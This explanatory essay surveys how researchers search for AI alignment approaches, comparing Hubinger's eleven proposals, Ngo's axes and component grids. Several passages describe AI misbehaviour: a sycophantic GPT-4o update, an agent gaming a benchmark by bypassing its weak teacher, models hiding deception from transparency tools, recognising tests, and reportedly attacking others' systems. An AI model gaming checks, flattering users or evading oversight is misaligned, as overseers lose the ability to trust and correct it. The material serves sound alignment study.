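# Searching for AI alignment approaches: enumeration, recombination, builder–breaker games and prizes

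## What it means to search for alignment approaches

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what the people who build or use it intend. Researchers have no general solution, but they have proposed many partial ones, mostly one at a time as ideas occurred to them. A smaller group has searched for methods deliberately by listing approaches, combining known techniques, asking critics to find flaws in proposals, offering prizes and, in 2026, using teams of AI agents. How well such a search did depends on how much there was to find, which nobody knows. Comparing the searches requires at least a clear idea of what they were looking for, which starts with understanding how developers make a model.

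### How developers train a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its "weight", and a large model has billions of weights or more. Developers choose a numerical objective and give the network examples. An algorithm, rather than a person, then adjusts the weights in small steps towards values that score better.

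The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the objective may be as simple as predicting the next word. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal of information but has not been trained specifically to be useful. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely in future. The rating, called the "reward", can come from human judgements or from an automatic check where the task allows one, as in mathematics.

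Developers pick an objective and some data, and the algorithm finds weights that score well. They never insert their intention into the model, and they discover after training how it behaves in situations that the training did not contain.

### What alignment means

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that current work tends to focus on behaviour, and that other authors use non-equivalent definitions.

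The disagreement matters for the search because the definition of alignment determines what counts as an alignment approach. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that people often disagree about which thing they are trying to align, as well as what an aligned thing would be like. On the most minimal view it describes, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. This definition is too broad to guide a search, because nearly every advance in AI makes systems better at tasks and would therefore count as an alignment method.

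"Intended" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that this makes an intention easy to reconstruct after the event, and that a bad outcome alone does not prove misalignment, since an aligned system can also cause harm by accident. The paper proposes setting the target in advance. Similarly, people searching for alignment approaches need to define success before they see which candidates succeed.

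### Outer and inner alignment

Training can depart from the designers' intentions at two points, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms that most later work uses to distinguish them. *Outer alignment* holds when the training objective rewards what the designers want. *Inner alignment* holds when the trained model pursues that objective rather than some other goal that also scored well in training.

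OpenAI ran into an outer failure in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. The update made several changes at once, and OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. To the extent that the ratings contributed, the training worked as designed by making the model better at earning approval, but approval was the wrong thing to reward.

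The standard example of an inner failure comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave nothing, so the objective was right. But in training the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

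The two failures need different fixes. More training against the same thumbs-up signal would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users. The CoinRun agent needed more varied levels, not a new reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. A proposal can therefore address one half of the problem without addressing the other.

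The boundary between inner and outer alignment is not sharp. Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment for models that themselves search among options according to an internal goal, whereas Langosco and colleagues inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour, so CoinRun illustrates the idea in a looser sense. The boundary also depends on what counts as part of the objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats alignment as the gap between a true objective and the proxy used in learning, and it counts the training data as part of the proxy. For example, a cow detector trained only on cows on grass may fail to recognise one on sand. By that definition, the coin that never moved during training was a defect in the proxy, and CoinRun looks like an outer alignment failure. Two researchers could therefore classify the same proposal differently while agreeing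 about how it works, so counts of how many proposals address each half depend on the definitions used.

### Approaches, families and procedures

An *alignment approach* is a proposed method for getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, stated specifically enough to criticise. "Teach the machine good values" is too vague to qualify. The *approach space* is the set of all approaches that could be proposed, including those nobody has thought of yet. A *family* is a group of approaches that share a central idea and usually fail for the same reason.

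People describe alignment approaches at three levels of detail. The least detailed is a broad direction, such as learning what people want from their judgements. A family is narrower, such as training a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A specified training procedure states the data, the formula the algorithm optimises and the order of the steps, so that an engineer could run it.

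Whether two proposals are the same depends on the level at which they are compared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from records of which of two answers people preferred. Developers use these records to train a second network, the reward model, to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that uses the same kind of records but no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It directly adjusts the language model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Both methods have the same objective, which is to maximize expected reward minus the penalty for drift.

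RLHF and DPO are different enough as procedures that an engineer has a real choice between them, but they belong to one family based on the same idea. Whether it is more useful to treat them as two approaches or one depends on the objection. One objection is that the language model will find bad answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO avoids this form of the problem because it has no separate reward model. The objection that people prefer the wrong answers applies to both, since removing the reward model doesn't change what people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often.

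The number of alignment approaches tried can depend heavily on whether one counts individual procedures or families of similar ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised 1,601 training methods, each specified in enough detail to run, to counter ten kinds of bad behaviour. Of the methods aimed at sycophancy, the tendency to cave in to a user's stated belief, 98% shared the central idea of training the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. Of those aimed at power seeking, 95% trained on preferences, mostly with DPO. The agents therefore tried a very large number of procedures but far fewer families, so any count of approaches needs to specify which of the two it measures.

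### Ways of searching

The simplest way to search is to list existing proposals and compare them on common criteria. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) does this. A second way is recombination, which joins techniques that each cover a different weakness. A third is to divide the problem into subproblems and look for approaches to each, which tends to expose subproblems that have none. In a builder–breaker game, one side proposes a method and the other describes a situation in which it fails, and they repeat this until the builder can't propose another method or the breaker can't find another failure. Prizes and funding calls invite outsiders to work on the problem. In automated search, AI agents propose approaches and do much of the testing.

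Each of these methods involves generating candidate approaches and judging them, and a search can do one well and the other poorly. Strict judging of four candidates can reveal a lot, but only about those four. A contest with hundreds of entries may reject the best ones if its judges are hasty. For most of the field's history, ideas were scarce enough that generating them seemed the harder part, but that may be changing. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which reports an experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them, now that agents can run many experiments cheaply.

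Judging approaches can also repeat the problem the search is meant to solve. A test score is a proxy for a good method, just as a thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer. In Anthropic's experiment, the task was to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. OpenAI, by contrast, released its sycophantic update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

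### Four questions for any search

We can compare searches as different as a literature survey and a swarm of agents by asking where the candidate approaches come from, what rules them out, how independent the searchers are, and what record the search leaves.

The source of a search's candidates limits what it can find. Chen and colleagues' agents started from a shared survey of earlier methods, compiled by other agents, and for each kind of bad behaviour they converged on the techniques that dominated the literature. People who have never read that literature will propose different approaches, many of them worse.

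Searches remove methods on very different grounds. A builder–breaker game may discard a method because of one imagined case. Chen and colleagues' system disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's general abilities, however much safer it made the model, and it gave each method only about half an hour of training on a single chip. A method that failed there may still have a workable central idea, because it was tested only on that model and with that much training.

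Agreement between searchers is stronger evidence when they work independently. If ten people who have never met arrive at the same family of approaches, that is some evidence that the family is easy to find, and perhaps that it has few rivals. Their agreement is evidence of very little if they had all just read the same survey. Anthropic ran nine copies of one model and gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

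The record matters most for the candidates that failed. Without it, a later researcher who notices a gap cannot tell whether earlier searchers missed the idea or tried it and gave up. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training began, and their system froze the text before any results came in so that nobody could adjust the reasoning to fit the score. Such records also let researchers estimate coverage, the share of the approach space that a search has reached. The statistical methods for this depend on how often each family turned up, which a published list of winners does not show.

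## Eleven proposals compared on four criteria: Hubinger, 2020

By 2020 researchers had published several detailed plans for training advanced AI safely. In May of that year Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, compared eleven plans on the same four criteria. He wrote that the existing literature rarely compared proposals and mostly dealt with outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. He therefore gave every proposal two components, one for outer alignment and one for inner alignment, sometimes adding one that the original lacked. He warned that the inventors of the ideas might not endorse his versions.

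### The four criteria

Two of the criteria are outer and inner alignment. For outer alignment, Hubinger asks whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective, and for inner alignment, how training can guarantee such a model.

The other two criteria concern whether anyone would use the method. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the procedure without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger includes both because a safe method that nobody adopts changes little. He treats "do nothing" as a proposal and finds it safe in itself but unacceptable, because it leaves the world no better off.

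Commenters on Hubinger's post disagreed about whether training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are separate criteria. One argued that they are a single quantity, because spending more on training improves performance. Another replied that performance levels off in most training setups, and further gains then require better algorithms. The first answered that developers can move to a larger model of the same type, as they did from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The distinction is clearest for a proposal whose design limits its performance, such as one that trains a model only to imitate people.

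### The parts and the proposals

People cannot easily judge the work of a system more capable than they are. Most of the eleven proposals address this problem by having an AI help with the judging.

*Amplification* starts with a human, H, who answers questions with the help of a model, M. H can split a hard question into easier ones and put those to M. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the human and model working together. In imitative amplification, developers train M to imitate the answers of Amp(M). As M improves, Amp(M) becomes stronger, which gives M a better target for the next round of training. With unlimited data, model size and training time, M and Amp(M) would eventually give the same answers. Paul Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It amounts to an enormous tree of people, each of whom answers a question by consulting more people. Since the tree contains only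 humans, its behaviour is easier to reason about than that of an unfamiliar machine, though the people in it could still go wrong.

Approval-based amplification instead trains M to give answers that Amp(M) approves of, whether or not Amp(M) would have produced them. People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have come up with, so this method may make M more capable. But the limiting tree now contains models trained to get approval, which may learn to offer bad ideas that sound convincing.

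*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes *recursive reward modelling*. This approach extends the reward modelling used in RLHF by having agents trained earlier help the human who provides the feedback. It assumes that a machine can learn users' intentions accurately enough, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without a written definition. Hubinger notes that the model can learn long-term strategies this way, which approval of single answers would not encourage, and he counts this as both a strength and a danger.

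In *debate*, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge.

These methods determine what the model learns to do. The remaining parts are meant to catch inner failures. Hubinger is most concerned about deception, in which a model with some other goal behaves well in training because misbehaving would expose it. Watching such a model's behaviour may reveal nothing, so most of the proposals use *transparency tools*, which are methods for working out what a network is computing from its internal activity. Researchers now usually call this work interpretability.

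In *intermittent oversight*, Amp(M) inspects M at intervals with these tools and tries to provoke it into misbehaving. M could become deceptive between inspections and hide the evidence. *Relaxed adversarial training* makes inspection part of training. Amp(M) estimates the probability that M would do something catastrophic, and the algorithm adjusts M to lower that estimate. This could steer M away from deception before it begins, but M might learn to pass the inspection while remaining dangerous.

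Looking for deception directly may be too hard, so Hubinger suggests that overseers check for *myopia* instead. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the consequences. Such a model should never choose deception as a strategy.

The table lists the eleven proposals in Hubinger's order, which he chose for ease of explanation. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

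| Proposal | What the model learns to do | Guard against inner failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. RL + transparency tools | Act in an environment that rewards cooperation, honesty and accepting correction | People inspect the trained model before release |
| 2. Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Imitate a human who has the model's help | The assisted human inspects the model at intervals |
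| 3. Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Imitate a human who has the model's help | Relaxed adversarial training |
| 4. Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Win the approval of the assisted human | Relaxed adversarial training |
| 5. Microscope AI | Predict data, so that people can study what it has learned | People check that the model only predicts and does not pursue goals |
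| 6. STEM AI | Solve problems in science, engineering and mathematics only | People check that the model considers nothing outside those subjects |
| 7. Narrow reward modelling + transparency tools | Do one kind of task according to human feedback | People inspect the agent and the reward model; the agent halts in unfamiliar situations |
| 8. Recursive reward modelling + relaxed adversarial training | Do many kinds of task according to feedback from assisted humans | Relaxed adversarial training |
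| 9. Debate with transparency tools | Win arguments before a human judge | The debaters inspect each other |
| 10. Amplification with an auxiliary RL objective + relaxed adversarial training | Imitate the assisted human, and also help that human earn reward in some environment | Relaxed adversarial training |
| 11. Amplification alongside RL + relaxed adversarial training | Help a human predict a separate RL agent, which the developers discard at the end | The assisted human oversees both models |

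STEM AI differs from the other proposals. Its model would know very little about people, so it would have trouble tricking them, and it could still produce medicines or new materials. But it could not help with alignment research, which involves thinking about people. Hubinger worries that it would speed up technological progress, including progress in building other AI systems, without making those systems any safer.

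### Debate on the four criteria

Hubinger's version of debate trains a model called Alice to win arguments against a copy of itself called Bob. Alice picks the position with the best chance of winning, and Bob has to defend the second best. Each debater can cross-examine a copy of the other from two moves earlier while the judge watches. Each can also inspect the other's internals and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking.

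Debate is outer aligned if honest and helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. Alice will then learn to give such advice, and after training people can ask for Alice's position. Hubinger calls it a very open question whether such advice is most likely to win. A complicated argument may be hard to defend even when it is true, so the honest debater would sometimes lose. He thinks cross-examination might reduce this problem. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center raised a different objection to debate and amplification, which is that a model may know things that no such process would reveal.

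The design makes inner alignment harder because overseers would like to rule out deception, but Bob's role requires arguing for things Bob does not believe. The debaters also need examples of deceptive models to learn to catch deception, yet the method is supposed to avoid producing such models.

Hubinger is fairly positive about debate's training competitiveness. In debate, a system improves by playing against itself, which had already worked for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But those games can be scored automatically, whereas debate needs a human judge, so developers can collect much less data. They could train a second model to predict the judge's decisions and use that instead, but this would raise new safety concerns.

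The argument that debate is performance competitive comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem. For problems in the class NP, a solution may take long to find but is quick to check. For the much larger class NEXP, even checking may take exponentially long. A judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in NEXP by listening to a debate with cross-examination, provided the debaters are arbitrarily strong. Hubinger reports that approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach NP by similar arguments, which makes debate look more powerful. He adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the difference could be very small in practice.

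### Microscope AI on the four criteria

In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data, then use transparency tools to find out what it has learned. People make the decisions, and developers do not build an agent. The idea comes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared studying a network to looking through a telescope, where the observer learns a little about the telescope and much more about the stars.

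The plan probably fails on outer alignment. Hubinger relies on an argument by Christiano about the universal prior, an idealised predictor that weighs every possible explanation of the data. Christiano argues that the best predictions might come from processes with their own aims, which predict accurately to gain influence over whoever relies on them. No computer can run the ideal version, and Hubinger says the approximations that computers can run might be completely fine.

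A reader asked why Hubinger counted this as an outer failure, since a predictor with its own aims sounds like an inner one. He answered that he judges outer alignment by how a model would behave if it got the best possible score on its objective, so if perfect prediction is itself dangerous, the objective is at fault. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that standard because the best way to score well on almost any real objective is arguably to tamper with the scoring. Every proposal on the list might therefore fail the standard if it were applied strictly.

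For inner alignment, the plan is to ensure that the model does not optimise, meaning that it does not search among options for the one that best serves a goal. This avoids having to check whether the goal is good. But it may be impossible to separate prediction from optimisation. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this person in this situation?" has presumably searched for the best action. Even if the two can be separated in theory, the tools have to detect optimisation before the model gets good at hiding it.

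Hubinger expected developers to have no trouble training powerful predictors, and cited GPT-2 as evidence. He was less sure how much work it would take to extract the predictors' knowledge. His biggest doubt was about performance competitiveness. Better-informed people might be enough for making a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, but not for fine motor control or for routine decisions that aren't worth paying a person to make.

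### Patterns across the eleven

Some of Hubinger's findings are visible only when the proposals are compared side by side. Proposals 2 and 3 have the same training target, so their assessments on outer alignment and performance are the same. They differ in whether the model is inspected between rounds of training or during training, which could determine whether it becomes deceptive. A paper about amplification alone could describe both proposals without making clear that they are different plans.

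Recursive reward modelling is one example of a proposal that did not originally require a check on inner alignment. Leike and colleagues mentioned that users could give feedback on an agent's reasoning as well as its results, but they made this optional and noted that it might be difficult in practice. In Hubinger's version, the overseer always inspects the model, and his assessment of inner alignment depends mostly on whether that inspection works.

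Hubinger observed in the comments that all the approaches need at least some interpretability for inner alignment to work, so their chances of success are not independent. If a deceptive model can evade detection by the transparency tools, every proposal loses its main protection against deception. Grouped by shared reasons for failure, the eleven are close to a single family on this point, even though their training targets differ.

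A trade-off also recurs across the proposals. Approval, long-term reward and an added reinforcement-learning objective could each make training more efficient or the model more capable, but each could also make inner alignment harder, either by giving the model a reason to trick people or by making myopia harder to verify.

Hubinger did not add up the results or name a winner, and readers can easily disagree about how the proposals do on the four criteria. One commenter graded all eleven proposals by how trustworthy they would be in unfamiliar situations, and put narrow reward modelling near the top. Another thought it one of the least trustworthy, because nothing in it helps the human do the checking.

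### The list as a search

Hubinger described his entries as "some of the current leading candidates". He gave no rule for choosing them and said the list did not cover all existing proposals. When a commenter asked how many more a full list would need, he replied that many of the additions would be new combinations of the same parts, such as recursive reward modelling with intermittent oversight. He had left such combinations out because they seemed to add little. He added that other people would have different ideas, and that the field had not explored the full space of approaches within current machine learning.

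The table contains six training targets that use AI help or debate (imitation, approval, recursive reward, debate, and the two mixtures with reinforcement learning) and three kinds of check (inspection with transparency tools, intermittent oversight and relaxed adversarial training). These make 18 possible pairs, and Hubinger's list includes seven. Some of the other 11 may be pointless, but the list includes no reason for rejecting them. Richard Ngo later described six axes along which such schemes vary.

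Grouped more coarsely, the eleven proposals contain far fewer ideas. Shah sorted them into seven that pair a recursive training method with a safety check, two that pair a non-recursive method with a check, and then microscope AI and STEM AI. Another commenter saw some version of recursive supervision in at least eight of the eleven. The commenter wrote that this convergence seemed a good sign for the idea, but also a risk, because the field was no longer diversifying. The convergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because amplification and debate did not come from separate groups. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 papers on both.

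Hubinger limited the search to proposals "under the current machine learning paradigm" and named three things that this excluded. Two of them, winning a decisive advantage with some technology other than AI and getting the world to agree not to build advanced AI, avoid the alignment problem and would not count as alignment approaches anyway. The third, making AI in a fundamentally different way chosen because its foundations are easier to make safe, is a real gap in the search. The number of such approaches is unknown, and the comparison provides no evidence about it.

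A comparison of this kind also cannot show that the list was complete, even within its limits. The four criteria test existing proposals but do not generate new ones, so even a perfect evaluation of the eleven would not show how many others the field had missed. The list was out of date within the year, when Hubinger published another proposal, *AI safety via market making*, and evaluated it in the same way.

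The work is an unusually good record, though, because later readers can check its reasons for 44 judgements and see which still hold.

### The components in 2025 and 2026

Some of the questions Hubinger raised in 2020 are now moot. He did not know whether powerful AI would require reinforcement learning or whether predicting text would be enough. Developers now train models to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. Basic reward modelling became a standard part of training through RLHF, and the flattering model version that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025 showed the sort of outer alignment failure he worried that training on approval could cause.

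Researchers have since tested whether the truth tends to win in debate, which he called a very open question. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024, with both human and AI judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

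Those experiments used debate to help someone reach an answer, whereas Hubinger's proposal uses it to train a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the proposal. A weaker judge scores a stronger model's answer, and the scores could then serve as rewards. In the debate condition, the judge also sees a critic's arguments, which helps, according to the paper's title.

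The advantage has limits. The same paper cites a 2025 study of four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system, which measured the gap in ability using Elo, the rating system used in chess. For a given gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every contest as the overseen system became stronger. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which weak models could judge strong ones until the gap grew too large. These results are discouraging for a method meant to supervise systems more capable than people.

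A related weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that nobody, including an honest opponent, can find the faulty step. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2025 the conditions under which debate can withstand such arguments. Their result does not show how often those conditions hold. All this work concerns the half of Hubinger's proposal in which debaters argue. The other half, in which they inspect each other's internals, depends on progress in interpretability.

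Oversight of a model by a copy of itself, which proposals 2 and 3 need, now has some experimental support. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" that shares an assistant model's weights and is trained to answer questions about the assistant. The training data covered what the assistant would do and what hidden traits it had. On new tests the observer scored 0.907, where 1 is perfect, and beat the baseline methods. An assistant trained to answer the same questions about itself in the first person scored 0.877. More training data steadily improved the results. The observer did not face an assistant that had learned to hide from it over many rounds of training, which was the danger Hubinger saw in intermittent oversight.

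Companies also check models during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue a training run. The company also uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour. Both practices resemble intermittent oversight, but they rely heavily on behaviour, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests erred on the safe side in that case by underestimating how often the models respected warnings, but they still did not measure normal behaviour.

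Transparency tools matter most because all eleven proposals from 2020 depend on them. Researchers first hoped to find neurons that each represented one concept, and then, from 2023, combinations of neurons that did. As *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts, that hope had faded by 2024 and 2025. Methods that worked on small artificial networks failed on real language models, and different teams produced different maps of the concepts in the same model. A combination that seemed to represent "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well as these maps or better.

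The two best-known industrial teams then changed course. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's group had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would be directly useful. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. It now focuses on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

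Urgency was one reason for the change. Overseers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

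One tool that fits the new priorities translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a snapshot of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The better the recovery, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A deceptive model would need to have such thoughts, so this is real progress on the problem Hubinger described. But the training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers and does not directly reward faithful descriptions.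 Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

Some people still advocate full understanding. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. If he is right, the components of a network are much easier to read than researchers had believed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything* that some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers were calmer. He considers it an important update but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

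Microscope AI depends most on how that disagreement is resolved, because it needs a tool that can show there is no optimisation anywhere in a network and can also extract what the network has learned about the world in a form people can use. For several of the other proposals, a tool that flags problems often enough could be sufficient.

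## Building new schemes by combining existing techniques

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo liked Hubinger's comparison but asked why it contained these particular eleven proposals, since combining the same components in other ways would produce many more. An approach that combines two or more existing techniques is a *composite scheme*. Most of the eleven are already composite schemes, because Hubinger paired each training method with a separate safeguard against inner failure.

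Recombination suits a systematic search because it requires no new idea, and the searcher can count the candidates before examining any of them. But the count can overstate the number of useful schemes, because some combinations make no sense, some repeat others under a different name, and several weak techniques together may be no stronger than one of them.

### Ngo's six axes

Ngo began with Rohin Shah's grouping, in which seven of the eleven proposals pair a recursive technique with a robustness tool. In a recursive technique, a model helps people supervise its successor. A robustness tool checks for dangerous behaviour. In Ngo's description, the recursive techniques all use Amp(M), the human assisted by the current model, to help train the next model. They differ in whether the next model learns to imitate Amp(M), to win its approval, to earn a reward that it specifies, or to beat it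 in a debate. One commenter objected that the judge in the original version of debate has no assistance. Ngo answered that the judge and one of the debaters can together count as the assisted human.

He then proposed six axes along which the eleven proposals vary: how much each relies on good human supervision, a particular structure of interacting models, competition between AIs, natural language, interpretability, and the choice of training environment.

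Imitative amplification is at the demanding end of the supervision axis because the assisted human has to identify a good action at every step. Approval-based amplification only requires the human to recognise good actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning only requires someone to recognise good outcomes. Microscope AI is at the other end and requires none of these judgements. On the competition axis, debate is at one extreme and STEM AI is at the other.

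Ngo hoped that the axes would suggest new proposals as well as classify old ones. For example, he wondered about a more competitive version of STEM AI that mimicked the way human scientists work. A position on the axes, such as "competitive, lightly supervised and not based on language", gives researchers a place to look, but they need a training procedure before they have an approach to criticise. Ngo also warned that comparisons on the structure axis would always be very subjective. Almost two years later, a commenter was surprised that the post had attracted so little further work.

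### The grid of components

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis, a general method for searching such combinations, in the mid-twentieth century. The searcher lists the features that any solution must have and the forms each feature can take, then examines every combination, including odd-looking ones that they might otherwise skip out of habit.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of axes. If each of Ngo's six axes had three settings, there would be 729 combinations. Later users of Zwicky's method reduce the work by checking settings two at a time for contradictions. Six axes with three settings each have only 135 pairs of settings, and each contradictory pair rules out the 81 combinations that contain it.

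Hubinger's components make a much smaller grid of four recursive techniques by three robustness tools. All three tools involve some inspection of the model's internals, so the column for transparency tools covers inspection without an assisted human overseer. The table uses his numbering to show which of the 12 cells his proposals fill, and gives an assessment of the rest.

| Training technique | Transparency tools only | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training |
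|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Empty: weaker version of proposal 2 | Proposal 2 | Proposals 3, 10 and 11 |
| Approval-based amplification | Empty: weaker version of the next cell | Empty: real option | Proposal 4 |
| Recursive reward modelling | Empty: weaker version of the next cell | Empty: real option | Proposal 8 |
| Debate | Proposal 9 | Empty: near-duplicate of proposal 9 | Empty: possibly incoherent |

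The seven recursive proposals fill five cells. Three share a cell because proposals 10 and 11 add objectives to imitative amplification. Giving those two mixtures their own rows would produce the finer grid of 18 pairs.

Three of the seven empty cells are in the first column. In these three schemes, people would inspect the model without its help, although the training method already provides an assisted human who could inspect it better. The schemes are coherent but have little to recommend them.

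Two empty cells are workable combinations. Hubinger wrote that recursive reward modelling would also work with intermittent oversight. Approval-based amplification could use intermittent oversight too. Relaxed adversarial training is more convenient there, because an overseer who is already giving approval can include safety in the same judgement. Separate inspections would take more effort, but the training would not directly teach the model to pass them.

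The debate row is harder to assess. Intermittent oversight would add little to proposal 9 because the debaters already inspect earlier versions of each other. The main difference is that a debater inspects its opponent when doing so might win the argument, whereas an overseer would inspect both debaters on a schedule.

Relaxed adversarial training would push both debaters away from deception, yet one of them has to defend an answer it does not believe. The combination is incoherent unless some condition allows this advocacy while still ruling out deception. Hubinger suggested requiring that a debater care only about the current debate, but thought this might be hard to enforce. He also mentioned training a model both to imitate an assisted human and to earn reward in a debate game, a scheme that has no cell in the grid because it combines two rows.

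Only two of the seven are clear additions, but the grid allows just one robustness tool per scheme. Allowing any set of one, two or three tools makes 28 cells, and some of the extra ones are more interesting. For instance, relaxed adversarial training may teach a model to pass the inspection used in training. A second inspection that developers kept out of training might reveal this.

### When every part must work, and when one is enough

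Whether adding a technique makes a combined scheme safer depends on how it relates to the other techniques. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates for any real technique.

In most of Hubinger's pairings, both parts have to work, because the scheme fails if the training target is bad or if the model learns to pursue something else. If each part independently has an 80% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that both work. Adding a third essential part with the same independent chance reduces this to 51%.

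Parts can also back each other up, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. If three parts each fail 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a model that has learned to hide its intentions, occurs with probability 10% and defeats all three layers. Each layer still fails 20% of the time overall, but half of its failures now come from the shared cause. In the other 90% of cases, each layer fails about 11% of the time, and all three rarely fail together. The total risk is about 10%, more than twelve times as high as before. Adding more layers with the same weakness would not reduce it below 10%.

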